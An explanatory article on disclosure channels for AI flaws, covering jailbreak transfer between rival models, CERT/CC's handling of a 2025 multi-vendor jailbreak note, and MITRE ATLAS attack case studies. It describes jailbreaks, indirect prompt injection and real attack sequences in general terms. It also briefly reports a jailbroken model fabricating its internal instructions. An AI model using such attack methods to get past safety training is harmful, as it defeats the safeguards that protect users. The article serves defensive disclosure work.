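# Shared coordination centers and flaw databases for AI vulnerabilities

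## Why a flaw in many AI models needs a shared channel

A shared coordination center for AI vulnerabilities collects reports of weaknesses in AI systems and passes each report to every company whose systems are affected. A flaw database records such weaknesses but need not notify anyone. Software security has had both for decades, but in AI they are newer, and some are only proposals. The case for them is that one input can defeat the models of several competing developers, while most reporting channels lead to a single developer.

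A flaw is any condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a violation of its safety, security or other policy. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit on purpose, and an incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already occurred. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training was meant to prevent, such as explaining how to write malicious software. A transferable flaw is one found in one model that also works on models from other developers.

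### Why the same jailbreak works on rival models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large bodies of text and then go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Each developer trains its models separately, but models from different developers still share many, though not all, of their weaknesses. Researchers noticed this early by comparing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with hosted models, which stay on their developers' servers. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), prompts that an automated system had tuned against two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, also worked more than 45% of the time on the larger hosted models Claude-1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5.

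Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why jailbreaks transfer between models. They gave 10,329 adversarial prompts to 20 open-weight models from three families, collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, and had another model score every answer for how harmful and helpful it was. To measure how similar the models' internal representations are, they listed which prompts each model represents as close neighbors of each of 10,000 harmless prompts, then compared the lists between models. A jailbreak that worked strongly on one model was more likely to work on a second, and its strength predicted transfer better when the two models were more similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. In a further experiment, they trained one model to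 imitate another's answers to harmless requests, and prompts built against the imitator became more effective against the original. This supports the idea that similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer.

An attack that breaks one model won't necessarily break another, though. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models given the same kind of safety training. Two models from the same initial training run broke on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984). The correlation fell to 0.811 if the runs differed only in their random seed, and to 0.779 if the training data also differed. The attack that worked best on one model was also the best on a sibling from another seed in only 27% of pairs. But the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model with a different seed and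 different data about 92% as often. Commercial rivals do not share their safety training, so their overlap may well be smaller. A researcher who breaks one model has good reason to suspect that others have the same flaw, but someone has to test those models to confirm it.

Better figures on commercial models come from the related problem of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 2025-generation models from nine developers. The organizers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the others at rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had succeeded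 against one of the weakest, Qwen3 VL, never worked on Opus 4.5. Forty-four is a small sample, and contestants could reuse a technique across models, which inflates the rates. Still, the asymmetry complicates disclosure, because the developer with the best defenses holds the attacks that its rivals most need to hear about.

Jailbreaks that work on several companies' AI systems also turn up outside research experiments. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight AI services affected by one jailbreak and seven affected by another. Each jailbreak worked on all of its listed services with almost the same wording.

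### Why a report stays with one company

A flaw report that reaches one developer usually goes no further. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even where the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. It points to competitive incentives. Warning a rival gives it free security work and reveals where the developer's own model fails.

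The need for secrecy also discourages sharing. A working jailbreak becomes more dangerous as more people learn it, so a developer that has not yet dealt with one has good reason to keep quiet. Even in a joint project whose coauthors included staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner laboratory only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Only two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the full set.

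Whoever finds a shared flaw has to tell everyone affected, and the forms make this tedious. Among the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, the shortest form has 7 fields and the longest has 53, and the developers' own forms cover only their own products. In mid-2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, but a researcher who finds that the same prompt works on a competitor's model has to report it again elsewhere.

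A researcher who finds a flaw in many AI models may have no way to report it to some of the affected companies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% addressed AI risks in their policies. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection. Companies that build models were more forthcoming than companies that build products on top of them, so the largest developers are probably more open to reports than these figures suggest. But when a jailbreak works on many models, some of the affected companies will decline to treat it as a vulnerability.

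### What software security built

Software security has long had a similar problem, because one faulty component can be in the products of hundreds of companies. Several separate institutions were created to handle it, and the AI proposals draw on all of them.

The oldest kind of shared channel is a coordinator, a third party that receives a report, checks it, finds and informs the affected makers, and manages the timetable. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's self-copying program, clogged thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, and their administrators had no shared contact for help. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected makers privately, agreeing on how long they have to fix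 the flaw, and then publishing it. They now handle some AI cases too.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list assigns a number to each publicly known software vulnerability. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, has operated it since 1999. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. The number lets vendors, customers and journalists confirm that they are talking about the same flaw. So many people depend on this that a threatened lapse in the list's federal funding caused alarm in April 2025.

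The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which builds on the CVE entries. The NVD adds a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected product versions to many entries to help defenders set priorities, but its analysts do not coordinate fixes.

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) lets member organizations share threat information in confidence. In May 1998, President Bill Clinton signed a directive encouraging critical infrastructure operators to form an ISAC for each sector. Banks formed theirs in 1999, and electricity companies, hospitals and others followed. Confidentiality lets members speak more openly, so a bank will tell other banks about an attack it would never describe in public. Outsiders, who may include the person who found the flaw, often can't see what members share.

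### Five functions of a shared body

The work of these institutions breaks down into five functions:

1. Intake: accepting reports, with some rule about who may report and what counts.
2. Validation: reproducing the flaw and checking that it is what the reporter thinks it is.
3. Routing: working out which makers have the flaw and getting the report to the right people there.
4. Embargo management: agreeing on, and holding everyone to, the period during which the informed parties keep the flaw secret.
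5. Public record: publishing a lasting entry that others can search and cite.

CERT/CC handles all five functions: intake, validation, routing, the embargo and the public record. CVE and the NVD chiefly supply the public record. An ISAC does intake and routing within a closed group, with varying amounts of validation. Some newer AI proposals are for a clearinghouse, which collects reports from many sources, removes duplicates, ranks them and passes them on. These proposals cover intake, validation and routing but leave the embargo and the public record unaddressed. Each case that follows can be judged by which of the five functions it performs. Its name is a poor guide, because a body that calls itself a center can do nothing but run a mailing list, and a database can grow for years without any developer learning of a flaw through it.

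### How model flaws differ from software bugs

The people who built these institutions designed them for ordinary programs. Model flaws differ from software bugs in three ways, and each difference makes some of the five functions harder to perform.

Most software bugs recur reliably under the same conditions, but a language model samples its answer, so the same jailbreak may work on the third try and fail on the fourth. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. This makes flaws harder to validate. If a prompt works on 5% of tries, a developer who tests it once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After ten tests that chance is still 60%, and it falls below 5% only at 59 tests. A company can therefore answer "not affected" in good faith and be mistaken. Angell and colleagues deal with this by reporting both the average and the highest score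 over ten answers to each prompt. A useful flaw report probably needs something similar, along with the exact model version and settings.

There is also often no patch that removes the flaw. A small code change fixes most software bugs, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that image classifiers have been vulnerable to subtly manipulated pictures for over a decade, with little progress toward a fix. Developers can usually make such a flaw harder to exploit instead. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks that one technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. It adds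 that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" for any model.

An embargo on a software flaw can end when the patch ships, but with a flaw in many AI models, somebody has to decide how much mitigation is enough to end it. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way even to rate a jailbreak's severity.

Finally, nobody can recall open weights after release. When the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access for every user, which it could do because it hosted the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot remove the copies people have already saved. Old software also stays in use, but the owner of an unpatched server is a potential victim and wants the fix. Someone who keeps an old model to jailbreak it has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

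Researchers disagree about how much should follow from these differences. Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, oppose separate disclosure centers for AI. They argue that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the code around it, and that software also has unfixable flaws. One example is Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors, which the industry manages by blocking known exploits and making attacks harder. They would rather extend the existing procedures by treating an unfixable weakness as a class, recording each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it, allowing longer timelines and involving more parties. Their objection to a second set of institutions does not rule out a shared channel, and involving more parties over longer timelines would give the coordinator more work.

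### The arithmetic of a hub, and a test case

Suppose 12 developers want to warn one another directly about flaws. Each needs a channel to the other 11, and each channel connects two developers, so they need 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 channels. Each channel requires named contacts, a secure way to send reports and some understanding of what the recipient may do with them. If the developers share a coordination center instead, they need only 12 channels, one each. Adding a thirteenth developer would then take one new channel instead of 12. An outside researcher would also write one report instead of 12.

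Counting links somewhat overstates the hub's advantage. Some pairs of developers have little to tell each other, and a handful of good bilateral contacts is worth more than 12 links to a center that nobody trusts. A central store of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target for attackers, a risk that Longpre and colleagues raise about the kind of infrastructure they propose.

To compare what different bodies would do, suppose a university researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from six developers. Five of the models are hosted. The sixth is open-weight, and people have downloaded it many thousands of times. The jailbreak works almost every time on some of the models and about once in twenty tries on others. The researcher has no contract with any of the developers and has not tested anyone else's models.

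Without a shared channel, the researcher has to find six addresses, fill in six forms and hope that each company counts a jailbreak as reportable. One developer might deploy a new classifier within days, while another might try the prompt twice, see two refusals and close the report. A seventh developer whose model has the same flaw hears nothing, because the researcher never tested that model. The developer of the open-weight model can improve its next release, but the jailbreak will still work on copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing the jailbreak would warn businesses that have built products on that model, but it would also help anyone who wants to misuse it.

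A shared body that took on this case would have to decide whether it accepts jailbreaks at all, and who reruns the prompt, on which models and how many times. It would need a working contact at all six developers and a reason to approach the seventh. It would also have to set an end date for the embargo when five companies can act and one largely cannot, and decide how much of the jailbreak to include in the public record.

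## The CERT Coordination Center as an existing coordinator for AI flaws

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models can already report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which will try to contact all of those companies. CERT/CC, which was set up after the Morris worm, accepts reports about AI systems through the same web form it uses for software. According to its *CVD Guide*, a handbook on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the center's task since 1988 has been to act as a central point for finding and correcting vulnerabilities in computer systems, and its staff count AI models among those systems.

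Of the 12 reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues compared, CERT/CC's is the only one that takes reports about any company's AI system, lets the reporter stay anonymous, and leads both to coordination with other organizations and to public disclosure. The form covers only vulnerabilities, so it excludes flaws that nobody could exploit on purpose, such as a tendency to give bad medical advice. Longpre and colleagues also found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know that coordinators such as CERT/CC exist.

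### How a case moves from report to publication

A case begins with the reporting form, which has between 23 and 29 fields, 13 of them required. CERT/CC tells reporters to expect a response within three days. Reporters who open an account on VINCE, the center's web platform for managing cases, can follow their case and talk to the vendors there.

Analysts then try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. CERT/CC may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or because its staff lack the time. It is more likely to accept a report if the vendor has been silent for about two weeks, the reporter wants to remain anonymous, the damage could be national or worldwide, or the flaw affects more vendors than one person could reasonably coordinate. A jailbreak that works on six companies' models meets the last condition. CERT/CC could still decline it as minor, since it has described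 even industry-wide jailbreaks as low in severity on their own.

If the center accepts the case, its staff contact the affected vendors and forward the report, with the reporter's name unless the reporter objects. Each vendor logs in to VINCE, reads the report and decides whether it is accurate. The staff also help the vendor develop and test a fix and warn downstream vendors, the companies that have built the faulty component into their own products. If a vendor doesn't answer, CERT/CC tries to alert the downstream companies itself, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway.

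CERT/CC's default embargo is 45 days. It starts with the initial report under the center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, but with the first attempt to contact the vendor under its step-by-step guide. The difference is small unless finding the right vendor takes weeks. When the embargo ends, CERT/CC discloses the flaw even if no fix exists. It discloses earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the remedy requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It will also negotiate the date with vendors.

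The CERT/CC staff say 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organization, and they doubt that a shorter one would speed up fixes. They also argue against keeping unfixed flaws quiet, saying that people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they have to go public on their own to force the vendor to act.

CERT/CC sends the vendors and the reporter a draft of its public advisory, called a vulnerability note, one or two weeks before publication. Vendors can add a statement, which CERT/CC publishes even if it contradicts the center's own assessment. A vendor with the authority to issue CVE numbers normally assigns one for its own product. CERT/CC assigns the number if the vendor declines, or if a case involves several vendors and it is unclear who should assign it. The number then goes to the CVE list and from there to the National Vulnerability Database.

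Anyone who submits a report accepts that CERT/CC has the final say over coordination and over what appears on its website. But the reporter still owns the information and may publish it elsewhere at any time, so the embargo holds only if both the reporter and the vendors keep it private. The center's main means of pressure on a vendor is the publication date.

### VINCE and the Vultron protocol

CERT/CC used to coordinate mainly by encrypted email, relaying messages between the parties. If one of six vendors in a case asked for a clarification, CERT/CC had to send it again to the other five. VINCE replaces this with one discussion page per case, which the reporter, the vendors and the center's analysts can read. A vendor that joins late can read all earlier posts. Users can write privately to CERT/CC but not to each other, and everyone in a case can see who else is taking part.

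This openness saves time when the vendors have a common interest in fixing a shared component. But AI developers compete on how safe their models are, so a company may not want to tell its rivals that a jailbreak gets through its defenses on most attempts. It can tell CERT/CC in private, but then the analysts have to relay messages again. Everyone admitted to the case also sees any working prompt posted in the discussion, and that prompt may stay useful to an attacker long after the case closes.

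VINCE also supports only one coordinator per case, CERT/CC itself, though members of another coordination team can join as participants. If a separate center for AI flaws were created, it and CERT/CC would have to agree on which of them runs a case, or handle the case partly outside VINCE.

How several organizations might coordinate a case without sharing a platform is the subject of Vultron, a protocol that Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, worked out at CERT/CC's parent institute. It consists of three linked state machines, each of which defines the conditions something can be in and the permitted moves between them. One covers the report and runs separately for each participant, who receives it, judges it valid or invalid, and then accepts, defers or closes it. Another covers the embargo, which the participants share: at any moment they have no embargo, a proposed one, an active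 one, an active one that someone wants to revise, or one that has ended. The third covers the case as a whole through six yes-or-no facts:

- whether the vendor knows of the flaw
- whether a fix is ready
- whether users have the fix
- whether the public knows of the flaw
- whether an exploit is public
- whether attacks have occurred

Six such facts allow 32 possible states rather than 64, because the first three must become true in order. The vendor must know of the flaw before a fix can be ready, and the fix must be ready before users can have it, so these three facts allow only four combinations instead of eight. The other three can vary freely, which gives 4 × 8 = 32. If every participant reports its changes of state in these terms, a coordinator can see that one vendor has a fix while another has yet to open the report, and can tell when an embargo no longer protects anyone.

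The scheme's two facts about fixes are hard to apply to model flaws. A classifier that stops most attempts is only a partial fix, and people running saved copies of an open-weight model may never get a fix. Vultron's account of the embargo applies to AI much more easily, because it concerns what people have agreed to, regardless of the kind of flaw.

### Sponsors and control

CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research and development center that Carnegie Mellon University operates under contract. The US Defense Department sponsors the institute. The Department of Homeland Security paid for Householder's report, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the vulnerability notes. In the machine-readable version of one 2025 note, CERT/CC lists the issuing authority as "CERT/CC under DHS/CISA".

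The CERT Coordination Center does not depend on AI developers for its notes, which helps when it has to publish something they dislike, but it does depend on the US government. Its disclosure policy lets it share a flaw before publication with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, and names its sponsors among the possible recipients. A US agency could therefore learn of an unfixed flaw in a French or Chinese company's model weeks before that model's users do. This gives companies outside the United States some reason to hesitate to work with the center, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek has answered a CERT/CC notification about its chatbot.

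### The AI Security Incident Response Team

In 2023 the institute created the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to define how to respond to incidents in AI and machine learning systems and to coordinate the response across the community. The institute's researchers had concluded that summer that the field urgently needed such a team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

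Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes a team, AISIRT, that analyzes threats and incidents, responds to them and leads research on reducing vulnerabilities. The team covers everything from shopping and lifestyle platforms to critical infrastructure and defense. The institute leads it and draws on specialists in security and machine learning from across the university. The announcement gives no headcount, budget or separate sponsor, but it ties the team to the response capabilities that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but AISIRT continued under Lauren McIlvenny, the institute's technical director of threat analysis.

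AISIRT has no intake of its own. Someone who discovers an attack on an AI system reports it through the ordinary CERT/CC form, and the case follows the ordinary procedure with AI specialists involved. Sinha and colleagues favor this approach. It also means that reporters do not have to decide in advance whether a problem lies in the model or in the software around it, which outsiders often can't tell.

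The number of AI reports the team handles is harder to establish. In an early interview, Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, the head of the institute's CERT Division mentioned "numerous" reports but gave no number. They concerned attacks through the data supply chain, attacks on algorithms, hardware and software defects, and scans by people trying to identify the models and frameworks an organization used. All of them were under embargo at the time. Coordinators normally keep such reports secret, but this prevents outsiders from judging the workload or success rate. The published notes do not provide a full count either, because CERT/CC does not publish every case.

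Carnegie Mellon University's article *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the FLARE-AI reporting form, which can now send reports directly to VINCE. In the article, McIlvenny believes many AI flaws are never reported and says that people who do report one often don't check whether other vendors have the same weakness. She expects CERT/CC to check across platforms, and to issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes so that companies building on the affected models also learn about the problem.

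### From software around models to the models themselves

Some of the center's AI cases are ordinary software cases. CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) describes a flaw in Keras, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. Keras lets a saved model carry program code. An attacker could add malicious code to a popular model and redistribute it, and the code could then run on the computer of anyone who loaded the model in an application built with a version of Keras before 2.13. The attack did not depend on what the model had learned. Because the note gives the version number, users can check whether they are at risk by looking up their installed version.

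A jailbreak has no such version number. People at the Software Engineering Institute saw this difficulty early. Their slide deck *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) opens with the question of what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A jailbreak fits that definition only if the developer's rules on what a model should refuse count as a security policy, and developers disagree about whether they do.

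Analysts at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined how vulnerability disclosure would have to change to cover machine learning flaws. They concluded that disclosures should put more weight on mitigations, because patches for these flaws are often partial and can be expensive or make the system perform worse.

By January 2025 CERT/CC was nonetheless publishing notes on jailbreaks. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covered a single OpenAI product. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the note, included a reply in which OpenAI thanked Dave Kuszmar, who had reported the flaw. The company said it was working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks while keeping them useful, the same trade-off CSET's analysts had in mind, but it did not promise a complete fix. Three months later, Cullen wrote a note on jailbreaks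 that affected most of the industry.

### The 2025 note on jailbreaks in several chatbots

The note, VU#667211, came out on April 25, 2025 and describes two jailbreaks that bypassed the safety training of well-known chatbots. Kuszmar had reported the first and Jacob Liddle the second. The CERT Coordination Center handled both reports as one case and concluded that the industry's models had a systemic weakness, which either report alone would have supported less strongly. It rated each jailbreak as low in severity but judged that their reach made an attack more likely.

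The first jailbreak affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and the second affected all of these except Meta AI. The note also lists each company the center notified, with the date and any reply.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement | Recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 6 | 50 | None | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | March 27 | Not affected by the first jailbreak; unknown for the second |
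| Google | March 6 | 50 | None | Unknown |
| Mistral AI | March 6 | 50 | None | Unknown |
| OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None | Unknown |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None | Unknown |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None | Unknown |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | – | – |

CERT/CC's default 45-day embargo, counted from the first notifications, would have ended on April 20, so the center kept close to it. But the publication date was the same for everyone, and X had only 17 days' warning. The center may have learned late that Grok was affected, or had trouble finding the right contact, but the note gives no reason for the gap. It also gives no reason why Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is on both lists.

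DeepSeek made the only statement on record. The jailbroken model had apparently produced what looked like its internal parameters and its developer's hidden instructions. After an internal discussion, DeepSeek's staff concluded that the model had made these up and that no real information had leaked. They classed the attack as a "traditional jailbreak" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

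CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, although the same note lists DeepSeek among the services on which the jailbreak works. DeepSeek's staff accepted that the prompt got past the model's safeguards but denied that this made it the kind of vulnerability they were responsible for. None of CERT/CC's three categories (affected, not affected and unknown) fits a vendor that takes this position.

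The confusion is worse in the note's machine-readable edition, which lets security software check automatically whether a product needs attention. CERT/CC's files in this format can mark a product as affected or not affected, but not as unknown. Six of the seven companies had the status unknown, so the file's product list includes only DeepSeek's, marked as not affected by the first jailbreak. No product is marked as affected. A program that relied on those fields would miss every service that the text lists as vulnerable. The file also identifies the jailbreaks by CERT/CC's own case number and gives no CVE number for either.

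It is uncertain whether anyone fixed the jailbreaks. In the note's solutions section, CERT/CC states that various affected vendors have provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it does not name them, and the only statement in the note is DeepSeek's. Other companies may well have replied privately or changed their filters without telling the center, since a developer has little to gain from publicly confirming that a jailbreak worked. The note contains no test results from before or after any changes. It also identifies services by brand name, without model versions or success rates, so a later researcher could not use it to tell whether a particular model had improved.

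The case shows that an existing coordinator can accept jailbreaks from outside researchers, notify competing companies on three continents, hold back publication for seven weeks and produce a public record that credits the people who found the flaws. Most of the proposals for AI have less evidence behind them. The evidence that coordination led to fixes is much weaker, and the 2025 note would have been more useful if CERT/CC had asked each company for a model version and a retest.

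### The six-developer case at CERT/CC

A university researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on six developers' models would fill in one form for CERT/CC instead of six for the developers. CERT/CC would probably accept the case because it involves several vendors who need to coordinate, though acceptance is not guaranteed. The report should include each model's version and how users reach it, whether through a website, an API or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details, and most reporting forms do not ask for them separately.

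It would be sensible to contact CERT/CC before joining any developer's bounty program. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* describes the programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may not disclose a finding elsewhere without the company's express consent. If the jailbreak fell within such a program, a researcher who joined before contacting CERT/CC might lose the right to tell the other five developers. Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for several leading developers, also finds that even a well-connected tester has no guarantee of action, since the laboratories listen but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetables.

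Next, the center's analysts would have to verify the jailbreak. They would need dozens of attempts on each model where it works about once in twenty tries, but the center's published procedure sets no minimum number of attempts. If the analysts made too few, they might leave an affected developer off the list. The procedure allows for a better protocol, but someone would have to write it and pay for the testing.

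CERT/CC would then invite the six developers into VINCE. Going through a coordinator helps most with companies that are hard to approach directly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), which covers the same 264 companies as the survey by Piao and colleagues, found that 39% of vendors dismissed AI-related reports or offered no way to submit them, and another 44% did not mention AI in their policies. A notification from CERT/CC with a publication date is harder to ignore than a stranger's email. Even so, most of the companies in the 2025 case did not reply publicly.

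The seventh developer, whose model the researcher never tested, is more likely to learn of the flaw through CERT/CC than if the researcher writes to each company alone. CERT/CC often informs vendors whose products may turn out not to be vulnerable, as its policy allows. An analyst who recognized the pattern could bring the seventh company into the case and ask it to run the prompt. However, the procedure does not require the analyst to look for a seventh company or the company to run the test.

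The embargo would end after 45 days unless the center had agreed on another date. This is workable for the five hosted models, since their developers can add a filter in that time and keep improving it afterward. A longer embargo would not fix the copies of the open-weight model already in use, and CERT/CC's rule at least sets a date for publication even if there is no fix. Before that date, the center would try to warn businesses that had built products on the open-weight model, as it does for any shared component. But with many thousands of anonymous downloads, neither the center nor the developer would know who most of these businesses were, and many would first learn of the flaw from the public note.

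For that reason, the wording of the note would matter more than it does for a patched bug. In 2025 CERT/CC described the two jailbreaks in general terms and printed no ready-made prompt. With the same approach here, CERT/CC would tell businesses using the open-weight model that they need their own filter, while giving attackers less to copy. This would work only as long as the researcher agreed to it, since CERT/CC can't stop them from posting the full prompt elsewhere.

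## MITRE ATLAS and its AI incident sharing program

MITRE, the nonprofit that operates the CVE list, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalog of the methods people use to attack AI systems. ATLAS covers systems from any company, whereas CERT/CC handles one flaw at a time and needs to know which products have it. Since October 2024, MITRE has also run AI Incident Sharing, a separate, confidential program through which organizations tell one another about attacks on their AI systems. ATLAS helps defenders recognize and prepare for attacks, and the sharing program may give them early warning. Neither has a published procedure for telling a developer that its model has a flaw.

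### How the matrix is organized

ATLAS copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of the methods hackers use against ordinary computer networks. It is a table in which each column is a tactic, the attacker's goal at that stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Below each tactic are techniques, the methods for achieving it, some of which divide into sub-techniques. Each technique has its own ID, so AML.T0051 means prompt injection in any company's security report. The catalog also includes mitigations, which can block a technique, and case studies, which break a real attack or a realistic exercise down into techniques.

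According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, 14 of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK and two are new. AI Model Access covers how an attacker gets to query a model or access its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as planting a backdoor or training a stand-in model to practice on, as Angell and colleagues did. ATLAS includes the ATT&CK tactics because an intruder may steal a password and move through a company's network long before touching its AI model.

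ATLAS has an entry for jailbreaking called LLM (large language model) Jailbreak. Verizon contributed the example of Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous X user who posts jailbreaks of the latest models and collects them on GitHub. The entry describes a kind of attack, while a source like CERT/CC's 2025 note lists the services on which one particular jailbreak worked.

### Growth since 2020

MITRE, Microsoft and several other organizations published the first version of ATLAS in 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix. The ATLAS website opened in June 2021, and the catalog has grown considerably since.

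| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May to August 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The first two rows come from MITRE's release notes (2021) and *Updates* (2025). In the last row, the tactic and technique counts come from the data file that MITRE (2026) dated May 27. For case studies, CyberDefenders gives the same number for that release as EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gave in August. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques, but that total probably includes sub-techniques, which would account for about 69 of them.

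ATLAS gained 20 case studies in its first four years and 24 more in the next eight months. Much of the newer material concerns AI agents, which give attackers more to hijack because they can act on their own. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit a single project, Secure AI, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. During the project, MITRE switched from major updates twice a year to monthly releases.

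Some techniques have only worked in a laboratory, so a longer list doesn't by itself mean that AI systems face more danger. In September 2025 MITRE therefore began to rate each technique by the evidence that it works. "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting, and "demonstrated" means that the evidence is stronger. Users can filter the matrix by this rating, so a small security team can start with the attacks it is most likely to face.

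### One case study, step by step

A fraud against the Shanghai tax authority shows how MITRE builds an entry. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who lead ATLAS and the MITRE center behind Secure AI, break it into four steps in a slide presentation. Two people in China wanted to get past the facial recognition that protected a local government's tax system:

1. They modified a cheap phone so that it presented a fake video feed.
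2. They took photos of real people from the black market and made crude videos of a head turning, blinking, and opening and closing its mouth.
3. With the videos and the victims' stolen details, they registered accounts and passed the identity check.
4. Through a shell company, they used this access to send invoices to supposed clients and stole $77 million.

The first two steps are preparation, the third deceives the model, and the fourth belongs under the tactic Impact. Each step matches one or more techniques in the matrix, and the techniques are linked to possible mitigations. A bank that identifies its customers by face can check at which of these steps its own system would have stopped the thieves. It might find that its app accepts video from a modified phone, or that it asks every customer for the same head movements, which a fraudster can prepare in advance. Blocking any one of the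 four steps would have stopped the attack, so the bank can start with the one that is cheapest to block.

Analysts can also compare several attacks, as MITRE's staff did in February 2026 with incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that makes decisions and completes tasks without constant human oversight. They mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers rely (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). A defense against one of these techniques should stop more than one kind of attack.

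More modestly, the matrix gives people common terms. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by consultants at Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

Another case study shows the limits of a catalog. Ray is open-source software for spreading AI work over many computers, and its interface for submitting jobs did not check whether the sender had permission. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) reports that people disagreed over whether this was a feature or a vulnerability, so security scans did not look for it. Attackers exploited it for seven months, stealing sensitive data and using other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. DeepSeek's staff had a similar dispute with CERT/CC over whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. MITRE's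 staff published their account of the Ray attacks in the fall of 2024, about six months after the security company Oligo exposed them. The account can help the next company that installs Ray, but the companies under attack in the meantime needed someone to settle the dispute and warn them.

### How the incident sharing program works

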